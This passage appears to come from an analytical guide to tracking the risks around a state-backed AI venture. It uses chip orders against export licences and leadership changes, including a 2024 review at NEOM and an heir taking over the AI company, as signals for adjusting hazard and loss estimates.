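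- Chip orders and export licences. An approved licence with no matching order suggests that the buyer lacks money or interest, while an order without a licence suggests trouble in Washington.
- Appointments. A new chief executive with orders to review everything, as at NEOM in 2024, is a reason to raise the hazard for a shift of attention. An heir who takes charge of the AI company is a reason to lower the loss from a succession.
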